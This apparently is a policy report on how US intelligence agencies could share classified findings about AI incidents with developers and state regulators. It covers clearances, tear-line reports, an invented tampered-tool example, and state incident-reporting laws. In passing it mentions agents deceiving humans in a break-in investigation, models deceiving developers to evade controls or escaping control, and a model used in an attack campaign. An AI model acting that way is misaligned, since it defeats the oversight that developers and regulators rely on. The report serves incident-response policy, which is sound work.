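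OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The investigators were allowed to say whether the cuts had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said the cuts had not, except where the report noted it. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". That goes too far, since the team reached detailed findings that did not flatter OpenAI, but the commenter was right that future access depends on the company's goodwill.

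### What a classified inquiry could have matched

An NSA team with clearances could have read the same transcripts in the same offices. It might have seen more than METR did, because a company has less reason to withhold trade secrets from investigators who won't publish anything. The government might also have persuaded OpenAI to reactivate the research model in a secure facility. And the NSA could have looked for signs that a foreign intelligence service had found the same weaknesses, which METR could not do.

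METR's team could tell OpenAI's researchers what it had found, hear why a finding was wrong and ask for more data. These conversations would have been harder in a classified inquiry. An agency that had mixed the transcripts with intercepts would have had to get those researchers security clearances first or leave out the intercepts. It also couldn't have used OpenAI's ordinary systems to analyze the classified parts.

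It could not have matched the public scrutiny. Readers of the METR report could see that its AI assistant was related to the systems under investigation, and discount the findings accordingly. The agencies benefited too. Edacheril Mathew, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, said technology leaders should study the recent test breakouts closely, according to GovCIO Media's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants to go further and legally require companies to publish records of what engineers asked and what agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

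The July incident was easy to open to outsiders because, as far as anyone has said, it involved no foreign attacker and no intelligence source. Classifying it would have done considerable harm and protected very little. If a foreign service had directed the agents, the government would have had good reason to classify how it knew that. Even then, most of what METR studied would have remained OpenAI's unclassified data, which outsiders could have examined separately.

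### Full and interim clearances

Section 4.1 of Executive Order 13526 normally requires an engineer to have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before receiving classified information. The order is available on govinfo, the government's publications site.

Getting the clearance takes the most time. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, puts the current wait for defence contractors' employees at 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. Its *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 156 and 227 days for the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. METR's three investigators were at OpenAI's offices eight days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. If they had applied for clearances on the day of the disclosure, at the current pace they would have received Secret clearances in early February 2027 and Top Secret ones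 in late March.

Hiring more investigators would not remove the whole delay. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* announced the fastest background investigations in more than a decade, with Top Secret cases taking 57 days by the end of the second quarter. But in the more recent figures for contractors' employees, the decision after the investigation is the longest stage, taking 126 of the 243 days.

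Responding to an AI incident may require more than an ordinary Top Secret clearance, because intercepts are often held in compartments. LawAI found that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, while Top Secret with access to compartmented information takes from six months to more than a year. Precise figures for the intelligence agencies are hard to trust. A 2023 review of seven intelligence organisations, cited by GAO (Congress's auditor), found that several did not accurately record how long their clearances took.

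Some of the best engineers can't get a clearance. Only US citizens are eligible, and LawAI notes that many of the country's leading AI specialists are immigrants. Agencies can give some non-citizens limited access, but a company can't count on getting it for the one person who understands a failed safeguard. Past drug use is another obstacle. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost none, while others may disregard use from several years ago.

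Agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearance decisions, but LawAI found that transferring an engineer's existing clearance can take weeks or months. These delays would affect many more people if the government adopted a December 2026 proposal to require clearances for cryptography work.

An interim clearance lets a person start work after an initial review of their paperwork, while the full investigation continues. ClearanceJobs reports that most cleared professionals start work before the final decision. LawAI's interviewees said an interim clearance can save several months. But agencies differ in how readily they grant one, and some restrict the holder's work so heavily that the clearance is of little use. An engineer with an interim clearance might be able to read a summary of the attack but not the intercept it was based on.

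### Clearing the company

A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before classified work can be done there. A federal agency or another company that already has one must sponsor it and show that the work requires classified access. The government then examines the company's ownership for foreign influence, and the company's senior managers need personal clearances. A developer starting from nothing would therefore need months to get a clearance, and one with large foreign investors might have to change how it is governed.

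A company with a facility clearance still needs separate approval and suitable storage to keep classified documents on its premises, and compartmented material requires a SCIF. Without these, cleared engineers have to travel to a government building each time they want to check a detail.

This is worth arranging before an incident for any developer whose models the NSA regularly tests. It would let a cleared group compare the agency's findings with the company's records in one building. But the rest of the staff would still lack clearances, and the group would have to keep its classified notes off the machines its colleagues use.

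### One-time read-ins and emergency disclosure

Agencies can also clear people for a single briefing. In April 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and brought them to its field offices for a classified video conference about attacks on their banks' websites, an FBI official told Reuters the following month. An AI developer's chief executive could receive a similar briefing without waiting for a full clearance.

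A one-time read-in works well when an agency has a specific fact to convey, such as who is behind an attack, but diagnosis usually takes more than one conversation. An engineer who runs a test after the briefing and gets a puzzling result needs to ask another question, and by then their access may have ended. Agencies also tend to invite executives, who can order a shutdown but may not know how the model works.

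Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to waive the clearance requirement in an emergency. The agency's head or a designated official may disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This includes ORCON reports, which normally cannot be shared further without the originating agency's consent. The disclosing agency must promptly tell the originator.

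An attack that could poison a city's water would probably qualify, but a model that quietly copies a company's trade secrets probably would not, although the developer might need the intelligence just as badly. In cases between these, a cautious official may wait for legal advice.

The order requires agencies to disclose as little information as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified after disclosure. An engineer who receives it therefore can't share it with uncleared colleagues. The agency could add more recipients, but each addition goes against the instruction to keep their number to a minimum. Emergency disclosure is the best of these routes for getting an urgent clue to two or three engineers, but a poor way to run an investigation with dozens of people.

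Agencies could speed up emergency disclosure by preparing for it. The section's implementing regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, lets agency heads set special rules for sending, protecting and destroying classified information in an emergency. The NSA could name duty officers with authority to disclose at night, and agree with each developer on whom to call. The order also lets the director of national intelligence, now Clayton, issue a directive on emergency disclosure of intelligence. He could use it to explain which AI incidents qualify.

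### Standing liaisons and collaboration centres

A company can avoid much of the delay by keeping a liaison, an employee who already has a security clearance and receives classified information on its behalf. The liaison knows whom to ask inside the company, and over time the agency learns how much the liaison understands. A good liaison can also tell the agency when it has misread a log, before it acts on the mistake.

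A briefing is of little use if the liaison isn't allowed to act on it. Suppose the NSA tells a liaison that an attacker controls a particular customer account, but forbids the company to close the account because that would expose the source. The company keeps serving the attacker, and the liaison can't tell the chief executive why. Some information is sensitive enough to justify this for a few hours. But before each briefing, the agency and the liaison should agree on what the company may do afterwards, and the agency should supply a tear-line, a version of the briefing that uncleared engineers may read.

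The government also has centres for working with groups of companies. The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020, mainly to help defence contractors, and added an AI Security Center in 2023. Much of the collaboration is unclassified, so NSA analysts can talk to company staff who have no clearance. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan and share information with a wider range of companies. Information still has to be cleared for release before an analyst can bring it into an unclassified conversation.

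By late 2026 these centres were part of a crowded arrangement that also included the NSA's model testing, the Treasury's clearinghouse and the Pentagon's planned early-warning system. A developer with an urgent problem could reasonably call any of them. The introduction to OpenAI's report on the July break-in names three outside organisations that helped it investigate, all private: METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike.

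CISA would be a natural place for developers to work openly with officials, but it may struggle to attract them. LawAI noted in 2025 that CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, was concentrating its resources on other priorities. Several researchers at frontier companies also told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a programme the department sponsored, because of its bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work. The NSA has more technical prestige but is also more secretive.

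Liaison arrangements favour large companies. A frontier developer can pay for cleared staff and a secure room, while a small company that adapts an open model may have neither. If the NSA warns only companies with liaisons about a weakness, those companies can fix their products first, even if nobody intends to give them an advantage.

Close contact can also weaken an agency's judgement. The large developers already have strong ties to the intelligence agencies. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, and that Anthropic's national security council includes David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director. Such people help companies defend against spies and understand what an agency needs. But an official who depends on a company for access, and may want to work there later,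 could be slow to conclude that the company caused an incident. This pressure can also affect investigators who take no salary from the company. METR, for example, admitted that it worried about future access.

Every liaison is also another person a foreign service can target. Constantin lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the recent espionage cases, and quotes a warning from Anthropic that people apply for jobs there under false identities. These risks have to be compared with existing ones. Mathew, the defence intelligence official, said roughly 600 organisations connect to JWICS, the network that carries much of the government's most secret intelligence. Adding two vetted engineers from the company that built the failed model would increase the risk only slightly, and they may be the only people with access who can explain the failure.

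### A reserve of experts with clearances

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, give them security clearances in advance, and call them up for days or weeks when a crisis began. Otherwise they would stay in their normal jobs, which would keep their skills current and cost the government much less than employing them permanently.

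A programme office would handle the clearances, ethics checks and requests from agencies. LawAI considered placing it in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. Each option has a drawback. NIST's AI centre, for instance, understands the technology but has few staff and little experience of emergencies. Former officials warned that people in civilian reserves are often confused about who is in charge, so LawAI suggests joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, around the big AI conferences that many reservists would attend anyway.

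The reservists would be special government employees, a status for people whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year. They could keep their usual salaries, which matters because frontier developers pay far more than the government does. LawAI thinks the executive branch could create the corps under existing hiring rules, but prefers an act of Congress, which could provide money and more flexible pay.

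Conflict-of-interest law would limit whom the corps could use. A federal employee, even a temporary one, commits a crime by taking a substantial part in a matter that directly and predictably affects their own finances or their outside employer's. An OpenAI engineer with company shares would be the obvious person to diagnose an OpenAI model, but might need a waiver to do so as a reservist. An engineer from a rival would know less about the model, and OpenAI might object to showing its training records to a competitor. The most useful reservists would probably come from universities and nonprofits. LawAI named Redwood Research as one such source of expertise. Eight months later, Redwood's Greenblatt went to OpenAI to study the July incident.

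Contracts avoid some of these problems, because the personal conflict rules for federal employees generally do not apply to contractors. An agency could keep experts on retainer, get them security clearances in advance and pay them only for the hours they work. LawAI's interviewees estimated that an agency with a suitable contract in place could order work within weeks, or at most a month or two. The experts would arrive too late for the first days of an incident unless the contract included a faster way to call them in.

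LawAI is right that clearing people before a crisis would do more good than trying to speed up clearances during one. The reserve would help most when an agency had to judge a developer's account of its own failure. But a reservist would still need the developer's records and someone on its staff to explain them. Once the reservist had found the cause, the engineer who had to change the model might have no clearance, so someone would still have to write an unclassified explanation.

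## Writing a tear-line report that others can act on

A tear-line gives the substance of a classified report without revealing sources and methods, so an agency can send it to people who aren't allowed to read the full report. Aftergood (2012), in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*, explains that the name refers to separating the most sensitive parts of a document so that readers can tear off the rest, literally or figuratively. In 2004 Congress told the president to issue guidelines for sharing information in its "most shareable form", and gave tear-lines as an example.

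After an AI incident, a good tear-line lets an engineer with no clearance find the affected systems and repair them. The rules encourage agencies to write tear-lines like that, but an agency can follow the rules and still write one that is nearly useless.

### What Directive 209 requires

The rules for tear-line reports are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2012). The Federation of American Scientists keeps a dated list of directives that still gives the September 2012 text as current. ODNI may change it, because a notice on its archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, states that intelligence policies are under review.

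A tear-line must carry fewer restrictions than the original report and, when possible, a lower classification. It can still be classified, so a Top Secret report could have a Secret tear-line, which would be no use to most engineers. The directive is stricter about unevaluated reports of domestic threats. If such a report identifies particular Americans, targets, places or methods of attack, it needs an unclassified tear-line with a description of the source's credibility. The writer uses "potentially credible" if the agency has a basis for believing the source, and "undetermined" if it knows too little to judge.

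The facts and judgments in a tear-line must be consistent with those in the full report. An agency can leave out who carried out an attack, but it can't blame criminals if it blames a foreign government in the full report.

Threat reports marked ORCON must come with a tear-line, so a Treasury official who can't forward an NSA report to the Federal Reserve may still be able to forward its tear-line. The rule exempts some documents, including the president's daily brief and finished assessments that combine many kinds of sources. The agencies' most careful analysis of an AI threat may therefore arrive without a tear-line, though recipients can request one.

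Agencies may leave eight categories of information out of a tear-line:

1. Details that identify a source, and related operational information
2. Counterintelligence information
3. Information from a foreign government that has set specific restrictions on it
4. Information about covert action
5. Information from sensitive liaison sources, such as cooperating foreign services
6. Sensitive compartmented information
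7. Information that a court has ordered agencies not to distribute
8. Anything else that the head of an agency exempts with the prior agreement of the director of national intelligence

The exclusion for compartmented information matters most in AI incidents, because agencies often hold intercepts in compartments. The NSA could leave out nearly everything it had learned from an intercept and cite the directive as justification.

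Each agency must name at least one contact for tear-line requests. The requester states who will receive the tear-line, how they will use it, and whether the request is routine or urgent. Agencies generally have seven calendar days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. An urgent request must concern an imminent or immediate threat to Americans or to the country, including its critical infrastructure, and the requester must justify the urgency.

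An agency that refuses must give its reasons within the same time limits. The requester can appeal to the agency's head, and if agency heads can't settle a dispute, they can take it to the director of national intelligence. The directive sets no deadline for appeals, so a request that is refused at first could take much longer than a day.

### How a developer or a state could ask for one

Only intelligence agencies and the intelligence offices inside other departments can make formal requests under these procedures, so an AI developer or a state official has to persuade one of them to ask. A bank regulator might go through the Treasury's intelligence office, and a state through the Department of Homeland Security or the FBI, which already pass some tear-lines to local responders. CISA is not an intelligence agency, so it would need help from Homeland Security's intelligence office.

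A developer can make a tear-line request easier to grant by supplying what the directive asks for. Suppose a company hears from its cleared liaison that the NSA has a report on one of its products. The company could ask for the affected version numbers, explain that 40 engineers need them to block those versions, and point out that customers are running the product now. It could also draft the text it needs, leaving blanks for the facts. The directive allows requesters to propose wording, and the agency that wrote the report must work with them to see whether it can use that wording.

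Companies without a liaison can't ask about a report they don't know exists, so the agency has to realise that they need it. The directive tells agencies to write tear-lines for those with legal authority to act on a domestic threat, including people outside the federal government, but it gives those people no way to enforce this. Aftergood also noted that the directive does not explicitly cover sharing with the public.

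As director of national intelligence, Clayton could close much of this gap without new legislation. He could name one office to take requests from developers and states at any hour and formally submit them on their behalf. The office should also pass on the reasons for any refusal, because the directive requires agencies to give those reasons only to the formal requester.

### An invented example

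The following example is invented. AgentFerry is a widely used program that connects AI agents to email and company files. The NSA intercepts a telephone call suggesting that a foreign intelligence service has tampered with AgentFerry. NSA analysts then download the program's published files, as anyone could, and find harmful code. They write a short Secret report, marking each paragraph (S) for Secret or (U) for unclassified.

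> SECRET (invented)
>
> (S) On Monday an officer of Country X's intelligence service told a colleague by telephone that "the guest has been aboard since four-two". The officer said that a second team would start using the stolen keys on Friday.
>
> (S) We have high confidence that the service tampered with AgentFerry. We have moderate confidence that it used an account stolen from one of the program's maintainers.
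>
> (U) Versions 4.2.0 to 4.2.3 contain code that copies passwords and access keys and sends them to a server at 192.0.2.44. The code leaves a file named afcache.idx. Version 4.1.9 does not contain this code.

A cautious official might release this tear-line:

> UNCLASSIFIED (invented)
>
> Malicious actors may seek to exploit AI agent tools. Organisations should remain vigilant and keep their software up to date.

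This wording protects the source, but readers couldn't use it to find the harmful code. It could even do damage, because a hospital still running the clean version 4.1.9 might follow the advice and install one of the versions that steal passwords.

A better tear-line would take only a few more minutes to read:

> UNCLASSIFIED (invented)
>
> **Affected versions:** AgentFerry 4.2.0 to 4.2.3. Version 4.1.9 does not contain the harmful code.
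>
> **What the code does:** It copies passwords and access keys that the program can reach and sends them to an outside server.
>
> **Signs of compromise:** A file named afcache.idx in the program's folder, or connections to 192.0.2.44. A system may be compromised even if you find neither.
>
> **Confidence:** We have high confidence that these versions contain the code, because analysts examined the published files. We do not know how many organisations have lost keys. This notice does not address who is responsible.
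>
> **Action today:** Stop every agent that uses an affected version. Save its logs, then return to version 4.1.9. Replace every password and key the agent could reach. Do not install a newer version until the maintainers confirm that it is clean.
>
> **For the maintainers:** Replace the passwords and keys of every account that can publish a release.

The table shows what the writer did with each detail in the Secret report.

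| Detail | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The telephone call and the officer's words | Removed | Country X would know whose call the NSA had heard |
| The second team's start on Friday | Replaced with "today" | Few people knew the date, but recipients need to act before it |
| Country X's role | Removed | The published files do not show who changed them, so naming the country would point to another source |
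| The stolen maintainer's account | Replaced with advice to secure every such account | The advice is normal after any tampering and protects the stolen account too |
| Versions, server address and file name | Kept | Anyone who examines the published files can find them |

The analysts knew where to look because of the intercept, but the tear-line is based on what they found there. This is often the best way to protect a source and still give recipients something definite. It also makes the warning more reliable, because the analysts have checked the code rather than relying on what an officer said by telephone. Some risk remains because Country X will still wonder why someone examined those files that week.

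The line about responsibility says that the notice does not address the question, which is true and reveals little. "Unknown attackers" would be false, because the NSA has high confidence that it knows who they are.

Agencies already publish warnings this specific. In February 2023 the NSA, FBI, CISA and other agencies issued a joint advisory on North Korean hackers who were holding organisations' data to ransom. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), the advisory listed website names the hackers used, the software flaws they exploited, and technical signatures for finding their tools.

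### Writing for the person who will use it

A second directive, number 208, covers this kind of writing. The 2017 version, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, replaced *Write for Maximum Utility* (ODNI, 2008). The 2017 version ranks five principles, the first of which is to know what customers need, how soon they need it and what level of classification they can receive. It also directs agencies to share their analysis with private companies when law and policy allow, and to seek feedback "aggressively".

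This ranking makes sense because different readers need different parts of a warning. An engineer at a hospital needs the AgentFerry version numbers, while the hospital's director needs to know that switching off the agents could delay appointments. The directive allows agencies to write alternate versions for different readers, but each version has to give the same facts with the same degree of confidence.

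The confidence level in an intelligence report describes how good the evidence is, and writers tend to drop it by accident when they shorten the text. Suppose an agency reports with low confidence, based on one untested informant, that attackers have altered a model used in power stations. If the tear-line states only that attackers have altered the model, a utility may shut down equipment because of a rumour. If a writer instead adds "possibly" to a confirmed finding to sound careful, busy engineers may leave it until next week.

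Repetition can create false confidence too. If the NSA, the FBI and CISA each send a notice based on the same intercept, a company that receives all three may think that three agencies have confirmed the threat independently. A shared reference number on the notices would prevent this.

The wording can also expose the source. Changing a few words of an intercepted sentence doesn't protect the source if an unusual detail remains. In the example, only two people may have known that the second team would start on Friday. Some organisations give each person a slightly different version of a secret so that they can tell who leaked it. Before release, someone who knows how the agency got the information should check how many people could have known each remaining detail. That person should not have final approval of the whole text, because they have a strong incentive to remove too much.

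### What audits found about usefulness and delay

Most of the evidence concerns government warnings about cyber threats in general, not only tear-lines. For its 2023 review, GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside organisations what made it hard to share such warnings with the companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirteen of the 21 named limits on sharing classified or sensitive information, ten named late sharing, and nine named a lack of information that recipients could act on.

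Officials from one industry council told GAO that federal warnings could be vague, and that companies wanted specific technical signs and advice on using them. Another council pointed out that the FBI had warned in March 2022 about attacks on election officials that took place in October 2021. Intelligence reports can hide the names of American companies to protect their privacy, and Transportation Security Administration officials found it difficult to learn which transport companies attackers had targeted, so they couldn't warn those companies.

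These complaints date back to at least 2010, when Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* covered an earlier GAO survey. Only 27 per cent of 56 industry representatives said the government was giving them timely and actionable threat information to a great or moderate extent. The two studies used different questions, so comparing them can't show whether sharing has improved.

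The latest joint audit seems more encouraging, but it defines timeliness loosely. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments concluded that federal bodies generally shared threat information in a "timely and adequate" manner in 2023 and 2024. They counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible", so a warning that spent three weeks in review could count as timely even if the attackers had finished by then.

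But the same audit also found problems with information sharing. The Treasury's security operations centre received information from CISA several weeks or months after the attackers became active. Defense Department staff sometimes waited weeks for enough information to act on. Treasury officials also complained that other agencies' threat information was usually classified, which made it much less useful, and that agencies often declassified it without any context. An IP address like 192.0.2.44 is of little help if nobody explains which program contacts it, when contact began or what to do about it.

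In 2024 CISA stopped sharing classified technical indicators (addresses, file names and other signs that help defenders spot an attack) because it decided the successes didn't justify the cost in technology and staff. This supports putting such details in unclassified tear-lines whenever possible. CISA was judging the cost of one way of using the intelligence, so its decision doesn't show that the intelligence itself was worthless.

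CISA also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that distributes unclassified indicators between computers. According to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the number of indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. One company supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. Meanwhile, the number of participants had fallen by 65 per cent since 2020.

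Indicators can be numerous without being useful. Commerce Department officials told the joint audit that many indicators from the service lacked the information needed to tell whether they were still relevant. An earlier inspection, reported in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system under 2015 cyber law* (2024), also found that their quality was "not always adequate" for identifying and stopping threats. The participants interviewed for the 2025 report found the service useful. However, only ten of the 135 participants the inspectors contacted gave their views, all of them private organisations, so satisfied users may be overrepresented.

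None of these audits measured how many attacks the warnings prevented. Agencies could start with simpler measures for tear-lines, such as the time from the first report to release and the share of recipients who found something they could act on.

### When several agencies have to approve the text

A tear-line takes longer to approve if it draws on more than one agency's secrets. Suppose the AgentFerry report also used a CIA informant and a message from an allied government. The NSA, the CIA and the ally would each want to check the text. If each took 24 hours, approval would take three days if they worked one after another, or one day if they worked at the same time and none objected to another's changes.

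Directive 209 lets an agency ask the National Counterterrorism Center to call a meeting where the agencies involved agree on a tear line's wording and recipients, but only for certain terrorism threats. It sets no time limit for the meeting and assigns nobody to call one about a tampered AI tool. ODNI could extend the procedure to AI incidents and let one editor release whatever all the agencies have already approved. The editor could then release the AgentFerry version numbers while the agencies were still arguing about whether to name Country X.

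Agencies can agree on public wording, even about a foreign country. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly accused Chinese AI companies of extracting the capabilities of American models. The companies were using distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's outputs. The warning described a continuing practice, so it doesn't show how quickly the three agencies could agree during an emergency.

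### Working faster than the 24-hour deadline

Software agents can do a lot in a day. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 8,640, and an attacker can run thousands of agents at once. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes attackers using agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

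The 24 hours also begin only when someone submits a request, and the agency may use them to write a refusal. Afterwards, recipients still have to read the warning and change their systems. But when a threat is imminent, Directive 209 requires agencies to prepare the tear-line as soon as they recognise the threat and to meet the requester's deadline. An agency can therefore move faster without new authority, though it has to prepare.

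The simplest preparation is a template like the AgentFerry notice, with fields for affected versions, signs of compromise, confidence and action. Agencies and developers should agree on the fields before an incident. For AI systems, the fields should include the model's exact version, the tools it can use and the permissions it had, because a model that is harmless in one setup may be dangerous in another. If the writer has to enter "not known" under signs of compromise, recipients will know that they can't rule out a problem by searching their logs.

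Agencies can also approve some kinds of detail in advance. For example, the NSA could let staff release version numbers and file names from published software without a separate review, unless the agency that supplied the intelligence objects within an hour. Reviewers would then have more time for difficult details, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak that attackers have shared only in a private chat.

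Machine-readable markings would help the text move between networks by letting software identify which parts of a document it may send to an unclassified system. They are of little use, though, without an approved connection to carry the text. In 2012, Directive 209 required the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to set standards for these markings. More than a decade later, the Commerce and Justice departments said during the joint audit that they still had no way to transfer indicators from classified sources to unclassified systems.

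A receiving company's software could read the notice and pause the affected agents within seconds. It should probably leave more drastic steps to people, because a mistaken warning could otherwise shut down thousands of healthy systems. Companies would also need a way to check that a notice came from the government, because attackers could send false ones.

AI could also speed up the drafting. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that AI could combine threat information automatically and help organisations share more of it. An agency would have to run the model on a classified network. A person would then need to compare the draft with the original, since changing "may have" to "has" would alter the judgment.

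The most useful change would be to write the releasable version first. Analysts usually write the full report and then remove the secrets, so the people who need the warning wait until the report is complete. In the AgentFerry case, an analyst could write the unclassified notice as soon as the published files confirmed the tampering, then add the telephone call and Country X's role in a classified annex. This would fit ODNI's directive on markings, which requires the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive controls. Writing the releasable version first would not work if the intercept were the only evidence, because the analyst would have nothing releasable to write.

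The first notice will sometimes be wrong or incomplete, so recipients need a way to reply. A company might discover that version 4.1.8 also contains the code, or that the suspicious file comes from a harmless program. A 2015 law gives companies some legal protection when they share this kind of information, but only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. If the protection lapses, a company's lawyers may want to review its correction before anyone sends it.

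## Informing civilian regulators and state agencies

A state emergency office or utility regulator can learn about an AI incident from the developer or from a federal agency. California has required developers to report the most serious incidents since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. No law similarly requires intelligence agencies to inform states.

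### What developers must report to the states

The three laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for not reporting them.

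| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
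| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Exception for conflicting federal contracts | Yes | No | No |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The laws cover only some of the events that most people would call AI incidents. A developer must report if someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights and death or injury follows. It must also report if it loses control of a model and someone is hurt, or if a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. A model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls must also be reported, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

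A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

The July break-in at Hugging Face might not have met this standard, because nobody was hurt and the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The hypothetical attack on water utilities might not qualify either, because a group of human hackers was directing the model. If a developer discovers that its model can break a common form of encryption, none of the three states treats that as a reportable incident until harm follows. The discovery might appear in the summaries of risk from internal use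 that large developers must send to the states, but those are normally due only every three months.

When an incident qualifies, the first report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the developer can amend it later. All three states also ask whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, but none asks who was behind an attack.

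The public can't obtain these reports through state records laws. The laws that require the reports also let developers redact national security information from documents they publish, such as their safety frameworks. Developers must describe what they redacted and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. This power to redact doesn't extend to the confidential incident reports.

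Once a report arrives, the state decides who else sees it. California and Illinois may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to national security and trade secrets. New York may pass it to other government bodies and has more freedom in weighing those risks. No state has to warn its utility commission or hospitals, so a report could go no further than the agency that receives it.

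States could also receive fewer reports. Each law can let developers comply by following a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report when they send it to the federal government. California and Illinois have no such requirement, although Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits. The early-warning system that Michael is building for the federal task force could become such a standard. But a state would have to read the rules to judge whether they were strict enough, and the White House has declined to publish its framework for testing models.

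The short deadlines are new. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, described New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Illinois followed New York with a law its governor signed on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Three days is long enough to write a short statement but usually too short to diagnose what went wrong, so states should expect early reports to contain mistakes.

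### What an intelligence agency can send to a state or regulator

Executive Order 13549, which President Obama signed in August 2010, governs how federal agencies share classified information with state and local officials. The Department of Homeland Security runs the programme. A federal agency must sponsor each official for a clearance, normally at the Secret level. The sponsor can request Top Secret or compartmented access only for someone with a demonstrated need. A state office can't store anything above Secret unless a federal agency runs the storage room full time.

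Governors can receive classified information without a background investigation, but they can't extend this privilege to their staff. A governor might therefore read an intercept about an attack on the state's water systems and be unable to show it to the emergency director who has to respond.

Much of the information for states goes through about 80 fusion centres, offices run by states and cities where police, emergency managers and federal analysts compare information about threats. The Department of Homeland Security posts intelligence officers to them and gives many of the centres access to a network for Secret material. States set up most of the centres after the September 2001 attacks to deal with terrorism and crime, so an analyst there may know whom to call at a water utility but not know enough about language models to ask useful questions about one.

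| Recipient | Most likely channel | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State emergency office | The fusion centre, or its own staff with Secret clearances | Intercepts are often Top Secret |
| State utility commission | Unclassified notices, or a classified briefing at someone else's building | It may have no cleared staff or secure room |
| Federal regulator of banks or energy | Its own cleared staff, or an intelligence office in a related department | ORCON markings stop it from passing reports to the companies it regulates |
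| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cleared staff who work with the NSA on testing | The Commerce Department has no intelligence agency to request a tear-line for it |

New York's choice of office may make it harder to compare a developer's account with a federal warning. The Department of Financial Services knows banks and insurers well and has experience with cyber incidents, but it isn't a homeland security agency. Illinois sends its reports to one, which should make the comparison easier.

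Homeland Security also sponsors clearances for people at companies that run critical infrastructure, so a power company's head of security may hold a clearance when nobody at the commission that regulates it does. The commission then has to judge the company's response without knowing what the company was told. Clearances take months, so a state that wants one of its regulators at classified briefings should apply now.

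### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports sharing in both directions. As of 5 December 2026, it is due to expire on 11 December unless Congress acts.

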